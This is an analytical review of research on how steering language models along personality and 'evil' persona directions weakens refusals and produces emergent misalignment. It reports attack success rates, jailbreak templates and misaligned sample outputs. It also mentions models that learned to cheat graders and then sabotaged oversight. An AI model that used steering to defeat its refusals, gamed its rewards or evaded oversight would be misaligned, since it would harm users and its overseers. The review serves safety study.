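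Describing a dark persona in the prompt raised compliance on every model, and did so more than the average persona. Much of this increase may come from the ordinary traits in the description. On Llama, a prompt for low conscientiousness alone produced an attack success rate of 41.4%, higher than any dark persona did. On both Qwen models, low agreeableness alone raised compliance about as much as the dark personas did, or more.

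The dark labels themselves had no consistent effect. The prompts for Machiavellianism and narcissism describe the same Big Five profile under different names, but narcissism had the higher ASR on Llama (35.0% against 23.5%) and Machiavellianism had the higher ASR on Gemma (51.3% against 39.9%).

Adding five harmless example exchanges to the prompt lowered the average attack success rate on Llama from 17.3% to 5.9%. To measure how much of that fall came from the examples alone, Li, Yang and colleagues tried replacing them with neutral ones and removing the persona. The rate was then 2.8%, but it still varied by persona, from 0.6% for the kindest personas to 9.1% for low conscientiousness. Identical prompts should not produce such differences at a temperature of zero, so the persona descriptions may have remained in the prompts.

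Steering toward dark personas did not raise compliance with harmful requests more than steering toward other personas on any of the four models. On Llama, it raised compliance from about 3% to 63%, but steering toward the other personas raised it almost as much. The fairest comparison is with the ten other personas that combine several traits, since those also add several vectors at once. Compliance for those ten averaged 70%, so the dark personas were, if anything, slightly less harmful.

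Steered Llama also complied least with requests for help with emotional manipulation and coercion, where we would expect the clearest change if steering made it more manipulative. Across all personas, the steered ASR in that domain was 31.2%, the lowest of the eight, while cybersecurity had the highest, at 86.2%. For the Dark Triad composite, steering produced slightly less compliance with manipulation requests than prompting did (32.0% against 36.7%).

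Some of the answers counted as unsafe were useless. In one example, the composite persona responded to a request for attack code with incoherent text that contained no code, and Llama Guard still labeled it unsafe. Such answers were most common for dark personas at higher steering strengths, so the attack success rate (ASR) for those personas may overstate how much usable help the steered model gave.

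### The prosocial persona

The most harmful steered persona on Llama was the one designed to be conscientious and agreeable. When the prompt described this "conscientious cooperator", Llama complied with 3.7% of the harmful requests, about the same as with a neutral prompt. When Li, Yang and colleagues steered Llama toward the same two traits, it complied with 81.8%, a result they call the prosocial persona paradox.

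The increase appeared in all eight domains, with attack success rates between 54% and 100% under steering. The paper describes the unsafe answers as coherent and well organized. When asked how to plagiarize without being caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered one called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began listing strategies.

Steering toward kindness and diligence was at least as harmful on this model as steering toward the Dark Triad. This paradoxical result is firm, and it matters more than the exact ranking of the personas. High openness reached 81.0% and a "stoic conformist" persona 78.5%. With about 380 requests, the margin of error on each figure is around four percentage points, so the cooperator persona does not clearly lead.

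Li, Yang and colleagues describe the personas' danger rankings on Llama as inverted between prompting and steering. The rank correlation across the 24 personas was −.37 (p = .074), so the general inversion is uncertain. The change for the cooperator is clear, however, and a developer who had tested Llama only with persona prompts would have had no warning of it. On Gemma, the correlation was slightly positive.

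### Overlap with the refusal direction

The proposed explanation depends on the angle between a personality vector and the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses. If the personality vector points partly against it, steering toward that personality also makes the activations that reach later layers for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one.

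Li, Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each trait direction and the refusal direction in Llama. The figures below are their values averaged over the eight steered layers. A negative cosine means that steering toward the high pole of a trait also steers against the refusal direction.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | ASR, high pole | ASR, low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
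| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The cosines correctly predict which pole is more harmful for every trait except extraversion, whose overlap is the weakest. They also offer an account of the paradox. Because the trait vectors have length 1, the push along the refusal direction is the sum of the cosines, with the sign reversed for any low pole. For the conscientious cooperator, this is:

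−0.17 − 0.16 = −0.33

The steering push is applied at eight layers, and later layers keep most of what earlier ones add, so the total could reach about −2.6. Harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction by 2.5 at layer 8, and the gap grows to 7.7 by layer 24. The total push could therefore cancel a substantial part of the signal that leads to refusal.

The same calculation fails for the dark personas. Machiavellianism and narcissism use low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness and low neuroticism:

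0.17 − 0.06 + 0.16 − 0.07 = +0.20

The sum is positive, so the steering should strengthen refusal. The sums for psychopathy (0.14, if the listed profile is right) and the composite (0.08) are also positive. Yet all four had an attack success rate near 60% or above, so overlap with refusal can't explain why dark steering made Llama comply. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best for single traits and that combinations behave in ways it doesn't capture.

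A push against refusal does not fully explain the single-trait results either. Moving toward refusal should leave the ASR at or below the unsteered 3.3%, but both poles of every trait exceed it. The safer pole of each trait averaged 34%, about ten times the baseline. Something other than a push against refusal must have raised compliance, and the direction of steering determined how far it rose.

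### A broader test of the overlap

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for the overlap account with steering vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy, hallucination and openness. They built each vector from multiple-choice answers and steered six models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They then gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both plainly and with two simple jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings meant to stop a model from refusing.

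Without a jailbreak template, steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 percentage points. With one, steering could raise the ASR by up to 57 points or lower it by up to 50, depending on the behavior. In an extreme case, steering Qwen2.5-14B toward "self-awareness" raised its ASR from 4% to 42% without a template, and to 80% with one.

For each vector, they computed how steeply the ASR changes between strong negative and strong positive steering:

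slope = (ASR at +1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

Under one of the two templates, this slope had a correlation of between −.92 and −.95 with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relation (.15). When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, steering had less effect on the ASR. This is better evidence than the correlation that overlap with the refusal direction causes some of the effect.

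But the slope leaves out any effect that positive and negative steering share. If a model's ASR is 4% without steering and 60% at both steering extremes, the slope is zero even though steering has made the model far more compliant. A correlation near −.95 with the slope is therefore compatible with a large general rise like the one in Llama-3.1-8B. Overlap with refusal can account for the difference between positive and negative steering while something else raises compliance under both.

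The results for openness agree across the two studies. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering toward openness generally raised the attack success rate, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was one of the most harmful single traits to steer toward. Openness has little to do with callousness, so how immoral a trait seems is a poor predictor of how steering toward it affects refusals.

### Controls for steering strength

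Steering may simply have been a stronger intervention than the prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues ran two checks on Llama. In one, they steered five personas at five strengths.

| α | Average ASR | Rank correlation with prompted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3% | −.90 |
| 0.50 | 33.8% | −.90 |
| 1.00 | 54.8% | −.80 |
| 1.50 | 66.9% | −.60 |
| 2.00 | 70.2% | −.50 |

At α = 0.25, steering was less harmful overall than prompting, but the order of the five personas was still nearly reversed. The cooperator didn't fall below the low-conscientiousness persona at any steering strength. Excessive steering strength alone therefore can't explain the paradox.

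The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The paper gives p = .037 for a correlation of −.90, but an exact two-sided test with five personas gives .083. The five personas, none of them dark, were also unrepresentative, because at α = 1 the correlation is −.80 across them and −.37 across the full set of 24.

The other check matched steering to prompting by how strongly each persona came through in answers to 50 everyday questions, which a separate model rated on the Big Five. Of the steering strengths tested, α = 1 came closest to the prompts on average across three personas, including the Dark Triad composite. At that strength, steering toward the composite gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.3%, compared with 31.3% for prompting. For the low-conscientiousness persona, steering gave a lower ASR than prompting (29.5% versus 41.4%).

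Matching expression in this way addresses the objection that steering merely produced a more extreme personality, but steering may also have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to personality. The paper reports that steering moved activations three to five times as far as prompting did, but this measurement appears to be from α = 4, so the difference at α = 1 may be much smaller.

The personas' steering vectors also differed in length. When k vectors of length 1 are added, the squared length of the sum is k plus twice the sum of the cosines between all pairs, with the sign of a cosine reversed when one trait is high and the other low. The paper's cosines between traits give a length of about 2.1 for the Machiavellianism and narcissism persona and about 1.7 for the cooperator, compared with 1 for a single trait. This extra length may explain some of the difference between single-trait and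 combined personas.

### Models that barely responded

On Gemma-3-27B, the attack success rate (ASR) under steering was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every persona, compared with 10.7% for the neutral prompt. On Qwen3.5-27B, it ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, compared with 4.3% for the neutral prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that these models' safety mechanisms are robust to steering.

The steering may instead have been too weak to have an effect. The experiments used α = 1 with vectors of length 1 on all four standard models, but checked only on Llama that this strength changed the model's personality. If Gemma's activations are much longer, adding a vector of length 1 changes them proportionally less. Rating the steered models' answers to the 50 everyday questions would show whether the models had taken on the personas. Until someone does this, the flat compliance results aren't evidence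 that a dark persona is harmless in these models.

Qwen3.5-9B complied with harmful requests most often, at 44.5%, under the "competitive achiever" persona, which combines high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness. The four dark personas produced much lower rates, between 7% and 11%. The combination of traits mattered in this model, since the cooperator persona reached 23.5% although high conscientiousness and high agreeableness produced only 3.5% and 8.0% separately.

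Li, Yang and colleagues also tested ten of the personas on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Prompted personas produced an average ASR of 21.5% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 23.3% on QwQ-32B. For steering, they raised α to 4. On the DeepSeek model, steering toward the cooperator again produced the highest ASR, 60.0%, compared with 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite.

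The neutral persona already had an ASR of 28.8% on the DeepSeek model, which the paper attributes to the higher α. But the neutral persona has no trait at either pole, so the steering formula adds nothing to the activations at any α. If 28.8% is the unsteered rate in this setup, the composite made the model slightly safer, and so did steering on average, since the nine other personas had a mean ASR of 21.7%. On QwQ, the average across personas was 9.3% and the neutral figure was 9.4%, so steering had no overall effect.

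### Random directions

Compliance with harmful requests rose generally on Llama, which could mean that any sufficiently large disturbance weakens refusal. Li, Yang and colleagues do not report a control that steers with random directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, did use random vectors, though in a different setup. They added 1,000 random directions, one at a time, at a single layer and tested each on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Averaged over directions and requests, Llama-3-8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10% of the time. Their judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't inflate these figures.

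*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with random vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The abstract of a later version gives a range of 1% to 13%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the details of the experiment, but both versions find that random vectors can make a model comply.

Overlap with refusal probably doesn't cause most of this. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any fixed direction. The conscientiousness direction's cosine with refusal is ten times as large. A random vector is also as likely to point toward refusal as away from it.

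The pushes in this experiment were very large, however. On Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues made each vector twice as long as the model's average activation at that layer. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so the new activation has a length of:

√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24

This is in units of the original length, and its cosine with the original activation is only 1/2.24, or 0.45, so the later layers receive mostly noise.

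The 17% can't serve as a baseline for the 62% in the persona study because the two experiments used slightly different Llama models, steered at different numbers of layers, and measured strength in different ways. A proper control would add random vectors to Llama-3.1-8B at layers 8 to 15, with lengths matched to each persona vector. An ASR near 60% would mean that any vector of that length has about the same effect, regardless of personality. An ASR near 10% would mean that the personality directions themselves weaken refusal, although kind personalities would still do so as much as dark ones.

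Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 SAE features and found an average compliance of 11%. In the first version of their paper, they reported that compliance was 2 to 4 points higher with SAE features than with random directions under the same conditions, but in the later abstract they describe the two as comparable. Many of the features that broke refusals concerned harmless subjects. Berg and Lulla's three features may therefore also have weakened refusals in the larger Llama model, but higher compliance would not have shown that manipulation was the reason.

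Steering vectors built for harmless purposes can also raise compliance with harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a substantial increase in successful jailbreaks when models are steered toward general helpfulness or toward answers in a fixed data format. The paper attributes this to steering making the usual first words of a refusal less likely. Steering also moved the activations for harmful prompts toward those for harmless ones. If refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, many unrelated steering vectors could disrupt it, which would help explain why steering toward either pole of a trait raises compliance.

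### Strong traits with little loss of safety

Changing a model's personality doesn't necessarily change its compliance much. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each pole of each Big Five trait by contrasting system prompts and added it at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unsteered model had an ASR of 25.3% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Vector | Trait score before (0–100) | Trait score after | Change in ASR (points) |
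|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 63.3 | 88.4 | +4.5 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 51.1 | 69.2 | −4.8 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 93.5 | 93.7 | −0.4 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 2.8 | 83.8 | +3.8 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 45.4 | 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Solitary (low extraversion) | 30.5 | 46.3 | −1.3 |
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 90.8 | 95.9 | −1.2 |
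| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 7.7 | 12.6 | +0.6 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 13.0 | 45.6 | −4.2 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 96.1 | 96.6 | −0.3 |

The average change across the ten vectors is −0.2 points, so there is no general rise like the one that dominated the Llama results. Carelessness went from almost absent to dominant, but the ASR rose by only 3.8 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, and the smaller ones may be noise.

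The Qwen results for openness and neuroticism agree with the Llama results, since inventiveness was the most harmful and nervousness made the model safer. For conscientiousness, the high pole was far more harmful than the low pole on Llama, but on Qwen only the low pole, carelessness, raised the ASR. The prosocial paradox therefore doesn't hold for every model, at least at this steering strength.

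Self-interest is the closest of the ten traits to the Dark Triad, though Feng and colleagues define it mildly, as being competitive, skeptical and direct. Steering toward it had almost no effect on compliance. They conclude that safety training kept the model from taking on the trait and so preserved safety. But the trait score rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, so the result is weak evidence of how a self-interested model would behave.

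They also say more generally that a trait affects safety more when steering can induce it more strongly. But across the ten vectors, the correlation between the change in the trait and the change in ASR is only about .40, and most of it comes from carelessness. Nervousness, for example, rose by 32.6 points while the ASR fell.

Not all safety-trained models resist self-interest. On Llama-3-8B, the same method produced answers that a judge scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism. Feng and colleagues ran AdvBench only on Qwen, where the trait hardly appeared, so they have no attack success rate for Llama-3-8B, which did become antagonistic.

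## How dark traits relate to "evil" and misaligned-persona directions

Llama complied with harmful requests whether researchers steered it toward a dark persona or a kind one, so its compliance is poor evidence that it had taken on a malicious character. Researchers studying emergent misalignment look for that character more directly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers then looked for the internal direction behind the change.

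The "evil" and misaligned-persona directions produce much of the same conduct as Dark Triad traits, including cruelty, manipulation and a desire to dominate, although the researchers who found them did not start from Dark Triad questionnaires. A psychopathy direction might therefore be nearly the same as a general "evil" direction, or it might contain something that the "evil" direction leaves out.

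### How researchers found the directions

Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted the "evil" persona vector in 2025, using an automated method that generates contrasting prompts from only a trait's name and a short description. They found seven such vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). The other traits included sycophancy, hallucination and humor.

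Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started instead with models that had already become misaligned and looked for what had changed inside them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure how strongly each feature was active in both models.

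They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten of them produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most effective was one they call the "toxic persona".

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, skipped the autoencoder and used the whole change. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts and subtracted:

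v = mean(fine-tuned) − mean(base)

Both averages come from the same text, so differences in wording can't affect v. But v includes everything fine-tuning changed. For example, a model trained on insecure code may become both more malicious and more inclined to write code, and v would contain both changes.

Chen and colleagues named and described "evil" to obtain their vector, so it reflects whatever the model associates with their description. The other two methods do not specify "evil". If all three produced the same direction in the same model, that would be good evidence that the model has a general antisocial direction that does not depend on this description.

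### What steering along them does

Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it misaligned without fine-tuning, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

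Weakened refusal doesn't explain these answers well. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

Chen and colleagues obtained similar results with the "evil" vector. Adding it made a model talk about unethical acts, and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model reversed the unwanted change in personality, though the model then did worse on a test of general knowledge. When they added the vector during training on harmful data and removed it afterwards, the model picked up less of the trait, apparently because the vector already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced. This is good evidence that the vector helps cause the change as well as indicating it.

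Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the feature results to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice in the same field. They chose about 30 features per model whose strength had changed and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment.

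To test a feature, they steered the model and collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The last column below is the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% |
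| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% |

Of the 126 features, 25 (20%) induced misalignment. The researchers picked these features by hand because they sounded relevant, so the share among all features would be far lower. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had raised most. The random features produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The misalignment is therefore unlikely to come from steering disturbing the model in general. Berg and Lulla's study lacks this kind of control.

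The dominant feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Andy Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four Llama features and one of the Qwen features in an earlier search that selected features differently. The basic finding of 2025 has therefore held up in several model families.

### Steering with the fine-tuning shift

Cao and colleagues added their vector to the unmodified model at three times its natural length. Unlike the other groups, they measured compliance with direct requests for harmful help. The figures below are the share of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT that drew a harmful and coherent answer.

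| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Unmodified, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |

They conclude that steering with the vector is more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. The steered answers also contained less stray code. But tripling the shift exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made. When they varied the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the vector at its natural length (α = 1) produced harmful answers to only 0.32% of requests. The rate reached 37.4% at α = 2.5 and fell to zero at α = 5, where the text was almost always incoherent.

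Fine-tuning slightly lowered Llama's and Gemma's compliance on StrongREJECT, but steering them with an enlarged version of the average shift from fine-tuning raised it. The steered models were therefore not simply reproducing the fine-tuned models' behavior.

Cao and colleagues report that vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the insecure code seems to matter. But if the secure-code vectors were much shorter, part of the difference could come from weaker steering.

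They mention that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, since a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests. Their vector could raise compliance by pointing partly against the refusal direction, as some personality vectors do. Asking the steered models the open-ended questions as well would show whether they had become malicious or only more compliant.

### The assistant features

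Training that causes misalignment also weakens some features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several were related to answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Raising it in the misaligned models reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1%.

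Lowering these assistant features in the original model, by contrast, often did little to make it misaligned. The toxic persona feature causes misalignment when raised and reduces it when lowered, so OpenAI describes it as an active driver of misalignment and the assistant features as protective. Vetter and colleagues found the same kind of protection in open models. In Llama, raising a feature for the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

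Judging by these results, a model can stop sounding like an assistant without becoming malicious. This counts against placing "helpful" and "evil" at opposite ends of a single line, where any move away from "helpful" would be a move toward "evil".

If researchers build a psychopathy direction by contrasting a psychopathic character with the ordinary assistant, steering along it might weaken the protection that the assistant features provide. This is another reason not to use the assistant for the contrast. Using a kind character, such as a devoted nurse, would avoid most of the problem.

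### The gateway hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona vectors act as "gateway features". In their account, a trained model already contains many ways of responding to any question, some of them harmful, and its position along a persona vector determines which it uses. A shift along one direction can therefore change its answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests at the same time.

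The main argument is that narrow training could not have created all the harmful answers. In an experiment by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, a model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. It then named Hitler as someone it would invite to dinner. The training contained nothing about Hitler or dinner, so the model must already have been able to give such an answer, and training only made it accessible.

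Evidence from reinforcement learning strengthens this argument. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a set of written examples. This suggests that the model already had a malicious persona, which training brought out. Some models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

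Beckmann and Butlin add several findings from other researchers:

- Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports advice shifted models in highly correlated directions.
- Edward Turner and colleagues found that training reduces its errors faster by adjusting a persona vector than by learning only the narrow behavior.
- A direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers is normally weak for writing phishing emails, but becomes strong for them when the model takes on the evil persona.
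- Steering works best in the middle layers and hardly at all in late ones.

Of these results, the shared shift found by Soligo and colleagues is the strongest evidence for a single antisocial direction, because the two kinds of training have little in common beyond harmful advice. The layer result is weaker evidence because steering at a late layer leaves the model few layers to act on the change, so many directions would show the same pattern whether or not they were gateways.

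If the hypothesis holds for the Dark Triad, most of the harmful effects of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy would come from one shared disposition, which is roughly what factor D would predict in people. This would also explain why Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuned models became darker on all three traits, whichever one they were trained on.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss several persona vectors, including ones for sycophancy and hallucination. A model could have several antisocial directions that each produce many kinds of harm, so finding one doesn't show that it is the only one.

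### The case for several parts

The three strongest features in Gemma 2 are the best evidence that there is more than one gateway to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues steered the model with each feature on the same prompt, and each produced a distinct form of misalignment. "Megalomaniacal Declarations" produced a vision of "One world, one people, all worshipping me". "Prescriptive Gender Morality" produced rules about how men and women should behave, and "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric" produced calls for people to rise up together.

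Differences in the answers could still be superficial. A tyrant and an agitator might share the same readiness to harm people and differ only in how they talk. A better test is to lower each feature in the misaligned models and see how much misalignment remains.

| Feature in Gemma 2 | Misaligned answers when raised | Medical model, feature lowered | Legal model, feature lowered | Security model, feature lowered |
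|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Megalomaniacal Declarations | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Collective Mobilization Rhetoric | 31.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The megalomania and gender features cause misalignment at about the same rate. (The paper's summary lists the gender feature as the strongest in Gemma 2, but its appendix gives a slightly higher rate for the megalomania feature.) However, lowering the megalomania feature almost eliminated misalignment in all three fine-tuned models, while lowering the gender feature left much of it in place. If both features were the same antisocial direction under different labels, we would expect lowering either one to reduce misalignment by a similar amount.

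The effect of the Machiavellian feature in Qwen also depends on the training data. The feature responds to statements that a goal justifies harsh, unethical or illegal methods, which makes it the closest of the tested features to a Dark Triad trait. Lowering it reduced misalignment in the medical model to 4.2%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 20.7% in one place and 25.4% in another. In the legal model, lowering it reduced misalignment only from 21.3% to 17.9%.

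We should be cautious about this feature's place at the top of the Qwen list. Its rate of 16.3% is 39 answers out of 240, just one more than for the next feature, which detects role-play instructions. Also, none of the eight questions tests whether the steered model manipulates anyone.

Training can also increase some kinds of harmful conduct without increasing others. Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks by exploiting the way their work was scored. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Berg and Lulla claimed the reverse pattern for their three features, with more exploitation but no more deception. Neither pattern fits the idea that all kinds of harm rise and fall together along one direction.

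A defender of the single-direction view could reply that cheating shifted the model only slightly along that direction, enough to affect deception but not enough to make the model openly malicious. To test this, researchers could steer a model along the toxic persona direction in small steps and record which harms appear first. The reply would be plausible if deception always appeared first.

Estimates of how many dimensions personas occupy don't settle whether models have one antisocial direction or several. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and found that between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in the models' activations. Several of those dimensions could be antisocial. But most of the roles were not, so the extra dimensions may only capture differences between harmless roles, such as librarian and bartender.

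Cao and colleagues projected their steering vector onto spaces of increasing size and found that harmful compliance stopped rising at about ten dimensions. They still added only one vector at each layer, so the result shows how many components they needed to reconstruct that vector well, not how many kinds of harm there are. Steering with each component separately would show whether different components cause different harms.

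A harmful direction may also be a mixture, like the toy model's blend of manipulation and blunt wording. An "evil" vector extracted from examples that show both cruelty and domination would increase both, so it would look like a single disposition with broad effects. A single SAE feature is less likely to be a mixture, but it can be. The usual measure of misalignment can't distinguish a mixture from a single disposition, because it counts a plan for world domination and advice to rob a bank in the same category. To tell them apart, researchers would have to report each kind of harm separately.

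On this evidence, one direction can produce a wide range of harm, but others probably can too. The fine-tuned models in these studies mostly learned from the same kind of data, harmful advice presented as help, so their similar shifts may be weaker evidence about antisocial behavior in general.

### Villains and subclinical traits

An "evil" direction may also represent a more extreme character than the Dark Triad does. Vetter and colleagues ran the models on one million web documents and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and abuse, and sarcastic political commentary. The villain pattern was clearest for the dominant feature in Gemma 3.

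An ordinary person can score high on the SD3 without wanting to rule the world. The direction that makes a model talk like a villain may therefore miss the subtler conduct typical of high scorers, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, and might produce grand threats that few of them would make.

In the same study, Vetter and colleagues tested whether such documents could cause the misalignment. When they fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, lightly cleaned and paired with a suitable question, few answers were misaligned, and the models often became incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents caused more misalignment, raising it in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random documents.

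The researchers suggest that the model already represents a villainous character from its original training, and that fine-tuning links that character to the assistant role. If so, a psychopathy direction built from a character's statements might represent knowledge about psychopaths without making the assistant behave like one. Beckmann and Butlin cite a related finding that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not.

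### An informal test with an "evaluator" direction

Directions that seem unrelated to evil can also raise dark-trait scores. In an informal experiment posted online, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along the difference between prompts in which a script would check the answer and prompts in which a person would read and rate it. Steering toward the script prompts made the model more willing to kill in one test scenario and its answers to open-ended questions more Machiavellian and less agreeable.

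A reader then ran a quick replication and pointed out that the prompts differed both in who evaluated the answer (a machine or a person) and in what the evaluator rewarded (correctness or general quality). The reader separated these two differences, removed the part they shared, and steered with each remaining direction. The trait scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Direction added | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Power-seeking |
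|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 21 | 5 | 19 |
| Original (script versus person) | 34 | 30 | 5 | 33 |
| Evaluator only (machine versus human) | 44 | 37 | 15 | 42 |
| Criterion only (correctness versus quality) | 27 | 21 | 2 | 13 |
| Random, same length as the original | 31 | 23 | 2 | 24 |

The evaluator direction raised all three dark traits, by 10, 16 and 10 points. The random direction changed none of them by more than 3 points. These results are consistent with a general antisocial direction that a machine evaluator somehow activates. However, the original direction raised Machiavellianism in the first experiment but not in the replication.

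One random direction is also a weak control. In a test of whether the model would leak information, subtracting the same random vector gave a leak rate of 94%, while adding it gave 48%. The trait scores may vary less, but we would need to test many random vectors to know how often one raises all three traits by 10 points.

The first experiment also suggests that dark traits can change independently. In a text adventure game, steering toward the script made the model seek power and kill more often but deceive and manipulate less, even though the model's answers had become more Machiavellian. The researchers guess that a model has little to gain from manipulating a script.

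The replication also compared the original direction with several others. Its cosine with a "ruthless versus ethical" direction was 0.018, close to the value expected by chance. Yet steering with the original direction raised narcissism by 9 points and power-seeking by 14. Either these scores can rise largely independently of ruthlessness, or layers after the steering point turn the change into ruthlessness.

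### Splitting a trait direction

None of the results above includes the cosine between a Dark Triad direction and either the "evil" vector or the shift that causes emergent misalignment, which would be the most direct evidence of how they relate. The cosine with the "evil" vector would be fairly easy to measure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since Blas and colleagues built dark-trait directions for that model and Chen and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from it. Both directions would have to come from the same layer and, ideally, from the same kind of text, because a difference in method could lower the cosine.

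Suppose the cosine between psychopathy and "evil" turned out to be 0.6. We can scale both directions to length 1 and choose coordinates so that "evil" is e = (1, 0) and psychopathy is p = (0.6, 0.8). The part of p that lies along e is the cosine times e:

shared part = 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0)

Subtracting it from p leaves the remainder:

r = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The remainder is at right angles to e, and its length follows from the Pythagorean theorem:

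|r| = √(1 − 0.6²) = √0.64 = 0.8

A cosine of 0.6 between p and the "evil" direction would be far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but p's component orthogonal to "evil" would still be larger than its component along it. Steering along p with α = 5 would push the model 3 units along "evil" and 4 units in an orthogonal direction. The cosine doesn't show whether the orthogonal component affects behavior. That component might represent callousness without malice, or only a blunt writing style.

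Researchers could find out by steering with each part separately, after scaling both to the same length so that a difference in strength doesn't explain the result. As a control, they would also steer with many random vectors of that length.

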